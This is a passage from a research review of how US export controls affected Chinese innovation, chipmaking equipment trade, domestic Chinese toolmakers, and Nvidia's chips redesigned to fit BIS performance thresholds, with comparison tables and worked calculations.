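Relative to the comparison group, the companies that lost these imports increased their spending on research and development (R&D) by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Applications rose by 65.1 percent in fields related to the controlled goods and by 41.6 percent in other fields, so the companies did more than try to copy what they could no longer buy. The increases began soon after the rule and lasted until at least 2013, when the data end.

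These percentages make the change sound larger than it was. Before 2007, 12 percent of the companies applied for any patent in a typical year, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. About 32 percent reported any R&D spending, and that share rose by 3.6 points. Liu and colleagues measure spending on a logarithm-like scale. On that scale, the companies that started doing R&D account for roughly two thirds of the estimated rise in spending, if they spent about as much as the others.

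The patent result is also more robust than the R&D result. When Liu and colleagues paired each company with one that had similar sales, staff and research history, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The number of applications that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose, so the extra applications are unlikely to be mostly copies of foreign inventions.

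The comparison could still be biased because BIS chose the 59 categories mainly for their military value. If Beijing was pushing harder in the same fields for its own reasons, some of the measured effect would come from that push rather than from the rule.

### What their Chinese suppliers did

Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese companies that sold the controlled kinds of goods to these importers. The suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361 percent, while their other patenting hardly changed. The 361 percent increase is the study's most striking result, and it needs the most careful interpretation.

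The average supplier had filed only about 0.02 related applications a year. The increase was about 0.07, or one extra application a year for every fourteen suppliers. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the group, that is roughly 95 extra applications a year.

The way suppliers were selected for the sample also probably makes the increase look bigger than it was. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the suppliers of 2014 had been suppliers all along. The sample would therefore include, as an existing supplier, a company that took up the controlled technology after 2007 and was selling the product by 2014, but would leave out a company that tried and failed.

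Critics had predicted at least the direction of these results. By 2008 they were arguing that China would buy the goods elsewhere or learn to make them, and that the rule would encourage Chinese innovation. They were mostly wrong about buying elsewhere, at least for these companies.

The study now features in the debate about chips. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen 2026), a Harvard Business School article, presents it as a warning that export controls may backfire. Wen also co-wrote the study. The study is fair evidence that controls can prompt research, but it does not show a backfire in the strict sense because it does not measure how many of the controlled goods Chinese factories could make afterwards. The importers' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group. Liu and colleagues leave open whether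 the extra patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

### Companies on the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, whereas an Entity List designation names a particular buyer and in practice restricts almost everything American it might want to buy. BIS never added more than 25 Chinese names to the list in a year before 2018 and has added about 140 a year since, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). All three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

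Albertson and colleagues followed 149 of these companies between 2012 and 2024 and compared them with similar companies that were not on the list. Over the five years after designation, revenue was on average 58 percent lower than expected from the comparison, total assets were 36 percent lower and staff numbers were 33 percent lower. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only companies that BIS named before 2020.

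Profits and solvency, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts, did not change significantly. Albertson and colleagues conclude that a designation shrinks companies but does not, on average, put them out of business. The data cannot really support the claim about closures, because the sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after designation and so leaves out any that closed sooner.

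*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found much milder effects among manufacturers and technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Total assets fell by about 6 percent in the year of designation, and income did not change significantly. The fall in assets was not significant with another statistical method.

The two studies reach very different results for the same list, and how they treat corporate groups may explain part of the gap. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether a company on the list moved its business to a new affiliate. If many did, their groups lost much less than 58 percent of revenue. Hayakawa and Yang count every publicly traded company in a group as sanctioned if BIS has named any part of it, even though the restrictions did not automatically cover affiliates in those years. Their average therefore includes companies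 that lost nothing along with companies that lost their American suppliers, which makes the effect look small. The real loss is probably between the two estimates.

### Did they do more research?

The studies' results conflict directly. Cao and colleagues found that patent applications fell by 9.9 percent at the 182 listed companies they studied. The fall was 14 percent when the researchers gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

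The whole decline in patenting came from companies that had worked with American inventors before BIS named them. Companies without such partners did not patent less, and more of them may have begun to patent. Companies that already held many patents lost less than others. On this evidence, the main damage came from losing American colleagues, whom smuggled goods could not replace.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that R&D intensity (R&D relative to company size) rose by 16.58 percent in the year after designation, but with little or negative effect on what the research produced. If both results are right, the companies put more effort into research without getting more out of it, which could easily happen when engineers have to rebuild something they used to buy. Albertson and colleagues list several other recent papers that found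 more R&D or more patents after designation, so Cao and colleagues are in the minority on patents.

Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in R&D spending, and think that earlier authors misread a rise in R&D intensity, the ratio of R&D spending to assets. If a company spends 5 yuan on R&D for every 100 yuan of assets, and its assets then shrink to 94, its R&D intensity rises by about 6 percent even though its R&D spending hasn't changed.

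Shrinking assets can raise R&D intensity, but a 6 percent fall explains less than half of the increase that Hu and colleagues found. Explaining all of it would take a fall of about 14 percent. But if assets fell by the 36 percent that Albertson and colleagues estimate, a company could cut its R&D by a quarter and still show a 17 percent rise in intensity. R&D intensity is therefore a poor measure of effort for a company that is shrinking.

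Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Yu, Wang and Zhang's *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, a Chinese study of listed companies between 2010 and 2017, found that the controls reduced innovation at first, because companies had to import worse products, lost business abroad and had less to spend on R&D. In the longer run, it found, the controls pushed companies to innovate on their own.

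### Suppliers lost and found

The American companies that supplied these Chinese firms lost market value too. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two smaller lists. In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them.

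These figures reflect what investors expected, perhaps including more controls to come. But the suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 percent and their staff numbers by 6.6 percent, relative to similar American companies. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, much as exporters had done after 2007. Within three years they had not replaced them with customers elsewhere, whereas Nvidia had other buyers waiting.

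*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, describes similar side effects from the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia. Affected American companies also exported less of other goods and less to other countries, and their payrolls fell.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Crosignani's co-author Marco Macchiavelli, accepts that the controls cost American companies sales. It argues that these companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that the real danger is that foreign companies take those sales. Crosignani and colleagues found some evidence that this happened. Revenue rose at suppliers outside the United States that already sold to the restricted Chinese companies, especially those in US-allied countries.

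The restricted Chinese companies ended relationships with American suppliers and began new ones with Chinese suppliers. The number of suppliers per company did not change significantly, but this does not show whether the new parts were as good as the old ones. Albertson and colleagues found that the companies' revenue fell, which suggests that many of the new parts were worse.

Still, the gain for Chinese suppliers is the most consistent finding in this research. Liu and colleagues found it in patents after 2007, and Crosignani and colleagues found it in business relationships. Cao and colleagues found that patenting fell in the restricted fields but rose modestly in the fields whose inventions those fields had drawn on. The three studies use different data and cover different kinds of control, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain all three results.

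The table compares the studies. A plus sign means a rise relative to the comparison group, a minus sign means a fall, and a zero means no clear change.

| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of controlled goods against importers of dropped goods | About 10,000 Chinese manufacturers, 2000–2013 | Imports of controlled goods | − |
| | | | R&D spending, patents | + |
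| | Suppliers of controlled goods against suppliers of dropped goods | 1,998 Chinese suppliers | Related patents | + |
| | | | Other patents | 0 |
| Albertson and colleagues | Companies on the Entity List against similar companies | 149 companies on the list, 2012–2024 | Revenue, staff, assets | − |
| | | | Profit, solvency | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies on the Entity List against companies with similar patent records | 182 companies on the list, 2006–2021 | Number and quality of patents | − |
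| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies on the Entity List against similar companies | Stock-exchange companies, 2015–2022 | R&D spending | 0 |
| | | | Subsidies | + |
| Hu and colleagues | Companies on the Entity List against other companies | Stock-exchange manufacturers, 2013–2022 | R&D intensity | + |
| | | | Innovation output | 0 or − |
| Yu and colleagues | Companies exposed to the Entity List against other companies | Stock-exchange companies, 2010–2017 | Innovation, short run | − |
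| | | | Innovation, long run | + |
| Crosignani and colleagues | US suppliers of restricted companies against similar US exporters to China | 156 US suppliers | Share price, revenue, staff | − |
| | Restricted Chinese companies against other Chinese companies | Chinese companies on BIS lists | New Chinese suppliers | + |

### Why the results conflict

Export controls affect a market differently depending on whether they cover a product or a named company. When American exporters stop selling a product to China, every Chinese company that used it has a reason to look for a substitute, which creates a market for anyone who can make one. When BIS lists a single company, that company's customers can switch to an unlisted Chinese rival, so the listed company may lose most of its revenue while China as a whole loses little.

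Difference-in-differences exaggerates the damage in such a case. If a listed company loses 10 units of sales to the rival it is compared with, the estimated loss is 20. The method can also miss a response altogether. If unlisted companies step up their research because they fear that BIS will name them next, a study comparing them with listed companies would find no effect, even though both groups are doing more research because of the controls. Hayakawa and Yang mention something like this as a possible reason for their result.

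The choice of measure also matters, because a company can file more patents while its products get worse. Albertson and colleagues suggest that companies on the list lost sales partly because they could no longer get good enough components. Such a company might well hire engineers and file patents but still lose customers for years, so a rise in patents and a fall in revenue do not contradict each other. Patent counts can also understate how much a company invents. Cao and colleagues point out that a company that loses its foreign customers has less reason to file patents abroad, even if it invents as much as before.

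The samples also differ. Listed companies are often large and can raise money from shareholders. The average company that Albertson and colleagues followed had only about 640 employees before its designation, and a company of that size is probably less able to stockpile parts or pay for new designs.

Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to companies on the list rose by about 23 percent in the year of designation. The extra money went mainly to companies whose licence applications BIS was likely to refuse. Companies with a better chance of getting licences stockpiled parts instead.

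Hu and colleagues also name subsidies as one reason R&D intensity rose, and they found the strongest response in state-owned companies. After 2007, by contrast, the response came mostly from private companies, though Liu and colleagues had too few state-owned ones to be sure. The recent increase in research may therefore owe more to government subsidies, and less to the companies' own need for substitutes, than the earlier one did.

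For the question of whether the controls backfired, these subsidies should count as an effect if Beijing paid them because of the controls. But money given to companies on the list is not available to other companies or programmes, and none of these studies measures that loss.

Differences in timing help to reconcile the findings on innovation, but not those on finances. Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies for only a year after the year of designation, which is too short for most research to produce results. The gains after 2007 lasted at least six years, and Yu and colleagues found a loss that later turned into a gain. But Albertson and colleagues found revenue losses that grew in every year they could measure, so whatever these companies invented, they have not recovered their lost sales so far.

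### French cotton and Chinese rare earths

Two other restrictions had effects like those of the 2007 rule. One was a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars, which kept cheap British cotton yarn out of some French regions much more than others. The economist Réka Juhász, in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity. The effects on French industry lasted long after the blockade ended.

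This is probably the best historical evidence that a temporary loss of imports can create a lasting industry. But the blockade protected French spinners from imports of a finished product, and French workshops could already build spinning machines. That makes the spinners more like the Korean memory makers after 1986 than like SMIC.

In the other case, China imposed the restriction. In 2010, during a territorial dispute with Japan, it cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China mined nearly all of the world's supply at the time. Laura Alfaro and co-authors found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025) that new sources of supply appeared, and that industries outside China that depended on rare earths innovated and exported more.

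The rare-earth case shows that the response does not depend on Chinese industrial policy, since here it came from China's customers. But those customers were in many rich countries, all hit by the quotas at once, and could draw on one another's mines, laboratories and equipment makers, whereas China has to replace advanced AI chips largely on its own.

### From ordinary goods to AI chips

The 2007 rule was weak by today's standards. Chinese companies with plainly civilian businesses could still buy the goods legally, and some got advance approval as trusted buyers. Other countries sold many of the same products. A manufacturer that lost one American component could often have redesigned its product or switched to making a different one, and the rise in patents outside the controlled fields suggests that many did.

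A company that trains AI models has fewer alternatives, because the US rules restrict the chips, the memory and the machines for making both. More research helps with each of these, but takes a long time to result in factories. A Chinese patent on a better manufacturing process adds nothing to China's computing power until a foundry can use it to make working chips in volume.

In their study of the Entity List, Cao and colleagues found that companies lost less in fields where China was already close to the United States in top-quality patents, and more in fields where China was far behind. China is well behind in chip manufacturing, so this result also suggests that advanced chips should be among the harder cases for Chinese firms.

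There are also reasons to expect a stronger response. The reward for replacing Nvidia in China is far larger than the reward for replacing a specialised instrument in 2007, and Beijing's chip funds add to it. Experience also helps. After 2007, patents rose most at companies that already had some, and Cao and colleagues found that the companies with the most patents coped best with being on the Entity List. Huawei is one such company, and its R&D spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, the year BIS listed it, to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang, although it had also been rising quickly before.

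The chip controls have therefore probably led Chinese companies to do more chip research and to buy more from one another than they otherwise would have. Patent and R&D figures cannot measure how many more chips China can make as a result.

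## Chipmaking machines: suppliers in other countries and China's own toolmakers

The number of chips China can make depends heavily on its chipmaking machines, and the most advanced ones come from abroad. Toolmakers in other countries could undo US restrictions by selling China machines that American companies are no longer allowed to sell there, and Chinese toolmakers could do so by learning to build their own.

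### How the machines make a chip

A foundry builds a chip in layers. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, a lithography machine uses light to print a pattern on the film, and another machine etches away the material the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines inspect the wafer for defects. Lithography is the hardest of these steps to replace, because the wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the machine can print in one pass.

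EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think tank paper that argues for tighter controls. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML makes about 90 percent of the immersion machines sold worldwide.

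A foundry without EUV can still print fine patterns by splitting each one into several coarser ones. If a machine can't print lines less than 80 nanometres apart, the foundry prints every second line, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres and prints the rest. SMIC reached 7 nanometres this way in 2022. But each extra pass takes machine time and usually more etching and deposition. It also has to line up almost perfectly with the pass before, so more dies fail.

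A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and an immersion machine has to print the dozen or so finest layers two to four times. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a wafer needs 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours as it would at TSMC. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the institute cites costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and yields as low as 20 percent.

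Outsiders can't measure these yields directly, and some have been too pessimistic before. After examining the processor in Huawei's 2023 phone, the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that SMIC's 7-nanometre yield was good. It also found that one part of the processor performed about as well as the same design made on a newer Samsung process.

Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, by the American Enterprise Institute's estimate, and each can make at most 2.4 million passes a year. The paper estimates that these machines alone could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. A stricter calculation gives about 1.9 million wafers a year, if each wafer takes 80 steps and the machine prints twelve of them four times, for a total of 116 passes. This assumes the machines never stop and make only these wafers, whereas most Chinese factories make older chips. Still, 1.9 million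 wafers would yield far more AI chips than China makes now. The lack of EUV therefore seems to limit how good and how cheap Chinese chips are more than how many wafers China can print.

### How the controls on machines grew

Most of the steps below come from Gregory Allen's CSIS study of toolmakers, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, and from the American Enterprise Institute.

| Date | Step |
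|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Dutch government, under US pressure, cancels the licence for SMIC's first EUV machine |
| December 2020 | The US puts SMIC on the Entity List and bars sales to it of machines needed only for nodes of 10 nanometres and below |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced machines for the whole of China and bars Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence |
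| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands introduce controls of their own, after an informal agreement with the US in January |
| November 2023 | A second, wider round of US controls on machines takes effect |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its controls to more immersion machines and to measuring and inspection tools |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts more tools, and software that could adapt DUV machines for repeated patterning |

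The October 2022 rule cut off technical help as well as machines. Allen reports that, until then, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan advanced factories, train their staff and fix problems on the production line. Some also did contract research on advanced manufacturing for them. Trade figures don't show the loss of this help, which would make it harder for a foundry to raise its yield.

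Japan and the Netherlands imposed export controls later than the United States and restricted less. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the delay gave Chinese chipmakers about two years to stockpile machines that Washington wanted to keep from them.

### Who sold the machines instead

The fullest evidence on what other countries' toolmakers did comes from Bonnet and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They collected monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The figures cover 32 customs categories: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and 2 for wafers. They matched these figures with four rounds of US controls that applied to all buyers in China, leaving out the Entity List. Only the October 2022 and November 2023 rounds covered equipment.

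Their design adds a third comparison to the difference-in-differences method. Suppose Japan's exports of a controlled type of machine rise by 50 percent to China and by 10 percent to other countries, a gap of 40 points. Suppose its exports of uncontrolled chip equipment rise by 20 percent to China and 5 percent to other countries, a gap of 15 points. The estimated effect of the US control is the difference between the two gaps, 25 points. Subtracting the second gap removes the effect of any general boom in China's chip industry. Exports of the controlled and uncontrolled goods had followed similar paths before the controls.

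After the controls, US chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. The evidence for that estimate is fairly weak, but a second method gave a larger and clearer fall of 36 percent. US equipment exports did not change significantly. Equipment exports to China from the other six exporters rose by 66.2 percent on average, or about $11.45 billion a year.

| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
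|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −21% |
| EU | +139% | No clear change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weak evidence) |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

Bonnet and colleagues attribute Taiwan's fall to its close ties with American chip companies, which give Taiwanese exporters strong reasons to follow US rules. The rise in exports from elsewhere was small at first and became much larger after about eight months. The first round of equipment controls raised these exports by 28 percent and the second by 74 percent.

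American equipment exports held steady while those of the other six exporters rose overall, so China imported more equipment in the controlled categories than it would have without the controls. By value, this looks like a backfire, but the study doesn't measure capability. A single customs category can include both the most advanced machines and very simple ones, so China could spend billions more on equipment without getting an EUV machine.

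For the same reason, the study can't show how the controls affected advanced chipmaking. It found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, which rose sharply in 2023 as new factories opened. But most of the chips China makes are older types, and the production figures do not separate them from advanced ones.

### What else could explain the rise

Bonnet and colleagues think Chinese companies were partly hurrying to buy before the Dutch and Japanese rules tightened. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. In his CSIS study, Allen infers that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

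Later figures fit this explanation. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20 percent in 2026 even without new restrictions, according to The Next Web. The share would also fall if ASML sold more machines elsewhere. But to the extent that China bought early, the rise overstates how many extra machines it will end up with. A factory that buys a machine in 2023 instead of 2026, as it had planned, avoids a later rule, which is a leak rather than a backfire.

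China was also building many subsidised factories for older chips, which need machines in the same customs categories as advanced ones. The study's design accounts for a general boom in Chinese demand, but not for a boom limited to the types of machine that Washington controlled. When Bonnet and colleagues also allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of related products, the estimated rise in equipment exports fell from 66 percent to 37 percent, or from $11.45 billion to roughly $6.4 billion a year, though it was still statistically significant. A good part of the original estimate may therefore reflect factories that China would have built anyway.

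Some of the machines counted as coming from other countries were made by American companies. In 2021 the three largest US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, sold 1.6 times as much chip equipment in China as US customs recorded being shipped there, according to Allen's CSIS study. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. The companies had expanded factories in Singapore and Malaysia, at first partly because some US rules applied only to goods shipped from the United States. This probably explains some of Singapore's rise, but very little of the EU's or Japan's.

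Allen concludes from this that controls leaving other suppliers free to sell have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits, because American companies move production abroad and Chinese customers still look for substitutes.

### Congress and the allies in 2026

Members of Congress from both parties want to close the gap by law. They introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions. If they refused, the United States would apply the restrictions to their machines through the foreign direct product rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the rule could cover these machines because even ASML's contain some American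 technology.

The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would restrict repairs as well as sales. It asks allies to refuse licences for servicing machines at certain Chinese factories. That could hurt the factories more than a ban on new sales, because immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it on site.

The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). After objections from allies and American companies, the sponsors removed some restrictions but kept a countrywide one on immersion machines (Reuters, *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*). A softened version is in the annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, before any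 vote (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld it would still stop sales of several important machines China can buy today.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in making this argument because it would lose revenue under the bill. But Chinese toolmakers have already had several years to respond to export controls.

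### What Chinese toolmakers can make

Naura makes furnaces and machines for etching and deposition, and AMEC specialises in etching. Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment (SMEE) makes lithography machines. SiCarrier, a newer company in Shenzhen with ties to Huawei, is developing many kinds of machine. Huawei also has toolmaking businesses. Neither they nor SMEE publish accounts, so outsiders probably underestimate how much China spends on this work.

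According to Allen's CSIS study, Chinese toolmakers had an estimated 3.2 percent of world sales in 2023 and 9.6 percent of sales to factories in China. The research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 percent. Nearly all of their machines went to factories making older chips.

The share has since grown quickly. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts it at 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. China spent $38 billion on imported equipment in 2024, according to a House committee report described in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. If both figures are right, Chinese toolmakers sold about $13 billion of equipment at home that year.

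A market share can also rise because competitors sell less. If Chinese companies had kept buying the same amount from domestic toolmakers, foreign sales would have had to fall by about 38 percent in a single year to lift the domestic share from 25 to 35 percent. ASML's Chinese business did not shrink nearly that much in 2025, so most of the gain probably came from higher sales by domestic toolmakers.

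Chinese companies are strongest in etching and deposition, where they now supply 40 percent of the home market. Naura reportedly provides 60 percent of the furnaces for certain heat treatments on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Shivakumar and colleagues think these gains come mostly from older production lines. But repeated patterning requires more etching and deposition than EUV does, so progress there could eventually help SMIC's advanced lines too.

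China's toolmakers are weakest in lithography. In 2015 the Chinese government set a target of making immersion machines at home before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. By early 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute, SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips and trying to make 7-nanometre chips with it by repeated patterning. China was therefore behind schedule on the first target, even though the export controls had given it an extra incentive.

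According to the Shivakumar study for CSIS, scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers, using parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. If so, China has come further than most people expected. But a foundry needs a machine that can print thousands of wafers a day with very few errors, and China would need its own suppliers of mirrors and light sources to build more than a few machines.

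### How much of this the controls caused

The Chinese government wanted its own toolmakers long before the US restricted much. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 roadmap set market-share targets for Chinese toolmakers for 2020 and 2025. The state chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015. Allen's CSIS study also cites $1.3 billion of state support for Naura in 2021, but this is weaker evidence, because by then the US had already blocked SMIC from getting an EUV machine and put the company on the Entity List.

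Allen also points to solar cells. The United States never restricted exports of the machines that make them, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. So China doesn't need an embargo to build a toolmaking industry. But solar equipment is much simpler than chip equipment, so the example is a poor guide to how fast China would have replaced foreign chipmaking machines without export controls.

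Shivakumar and colleagues accept that Chinese officials had pressed companies to buy Chinese products for decades, but think this policy worked badly until the controls came. The companies resisted because foreign products were better. Despite heavy state support since 2014, domestic toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of the market before the controls tightened. Shivakumar and colleagues think the controls made customers willing to accept worse machines because they could no longer count on getting better ones.

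An example from Allen, who argues the other side, supports them. In April 2018 the US cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips. The next year Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory maker, began replacing its American suppliers, a job that took more than 800 people working full time. No major US control applied to Yangtze Memory at the time. The company acted because it feared one, so part of the response came before the controls themselves. A study that compares the years before and after October 2022 will miss that part.

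The later rules also made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to improve, because they could no longer legally buy American components or expertise. Research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that Chinese toolmakers already had about as much money and enthusiasm as they could use, so the controls on components slowed them more than the extra demand helped them. He calls this only one plausible reading. Stockpiling of foreign machines may also have taken sales from Chinese toolmakers for a while.

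Allen's data end in 2024, before much of the jump in market share, and that jump supports Shivakumar and colleagues' argument. But they exaggerate when they say that the 35 percent share beat a government target of 30 percent. That target, from the 2015 roadmap, was for equipment at the 20–14 nanometre nodes, and the recent gains are mostly in older equipment. On balance, the controls probably did win Chinese toolmakers customers that subsidies alone had not. Whether those customers will help China make advanced chips depends mainly on lithography, where there is the least evidence of success.

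### SMIC with EUV machines

In AI Frontiers, Miller describes a counterfactual in which SMIC got its EUV machine in 2019 and bought many more, and the Chinese state spent heavily on using them. SMIC would then make far more AI chips than Samsung or Intel, second only to TSMC. Western companies would invest less because they would expect SMIC to drive down profits, as Chinese factories have done in older chips. ChangXin Memory Technologies would also have better machines and a clearer path to advanced high-bandwidth memory.

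The first step is well supported, since ASML had a buyer and only the missing licence stopped the sale. Each later step is less certain. ASML would have had to sell SMIC dozens of machines while TSMC, Samsung and Intel wanted them too, and the Dutch government would have had to keep approving the exports. SMIC would also have had to learn to use the machines well. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung struggled with poor yields even with EUV machines, but SMIC's results without EUV suggest that its engineers might have managed.

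The counterfactual also depends on which controls are removed. If the US had allowed EUV sales but still barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips, SMIC would have had both the machines and a large customer with no other supplier, and Miller's forecast seems quite likely. If the US had restricted nothing, Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC, and Chinese AI companies could have kept buying from Nvidia. SMIC would then have had to win their business from the two best companies in the industry, or rely on Beijing to force those customers to switch.

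## Nvidia's chips designed to fit the limits, and what DeepSeek did with them

While SMIC looked for ways to make advanced chips without EUV, Chinese AI developers kept buying American chips because Nvidia redesigned its products to fit the US limits. DeepSeek trained one of the best models of its time on these redesigned chips. Critics of the controls often cite that model as evidence that a shortage of chips makes engineers more inventive.

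### Two limits in October 2022

The October 2022 rule restricted any chip that scored at least 4,800 for computing performance and had links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes of data a second (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The A100 scores 4,992 and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS evidently chose both limits to cover that chip.

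The links between chips matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle waiting for data.

But a chip that met only one of the conditions needed no licence, so Nvidia had to change only one feature. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and left AI computing performance unchanged. The A100 became the A800, and the H100, whose links carry 900 gigabytes a second, became the H800.

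US officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. Nvidia instead adapted its chips quickly, and Allen's CSIS paper on DeepSeek explains how. Nvidia builds spare parts and tiny electrical fuses into its chips so it can switch off a defective section and still sell the rest. To make an A800, it took a finished A100 and blew the fuses that controlled the speed of the links. The H800 needed minor re-engineering. A software lock would probably not have been enough, because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, according to law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

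Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule was not working, but it did not change the limits until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI. The H800 was so similar to the H100 that there was little demand for large-scale smuggling. Legally redesigned chips replaced most of the supply that the control was supposed to block that year.

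### The formulas of October 2023

BIS tightened the rule to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI, as Export Compliance Daily reported. It dropped the condition about links and used two formulas instead:

*total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length*

*performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in square millimetres*

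A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models' computation consists mostly of these steps, and each counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip usually works about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score whichever format the manufacturer quotes.

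Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Its total processing performance is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The score is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip is half as fast but the bit length is double. Dividing the score by the die's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.

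Since October 2023, BIS has controlled a data-centre chip if it meets any one of these conditions:

- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more
- a total processing performance of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these limits. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, which is below the limit of 3.2.

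The density limit is meant to stop Chinese customers from buying many small, efficient chips that each stay under the performance limit. A chip with the H20's performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have broken the density limit, so Nvidia used the H100's very large die with much of it switched off. To raise performance above 2,400, Nvidia would have needed a die of more than 1,500 square millimetres. That is nearly twice the size of the H100's, which is already close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece, so the H20 is about as fast as the rule allows for a chip with a single die.

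The table compares the chips, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

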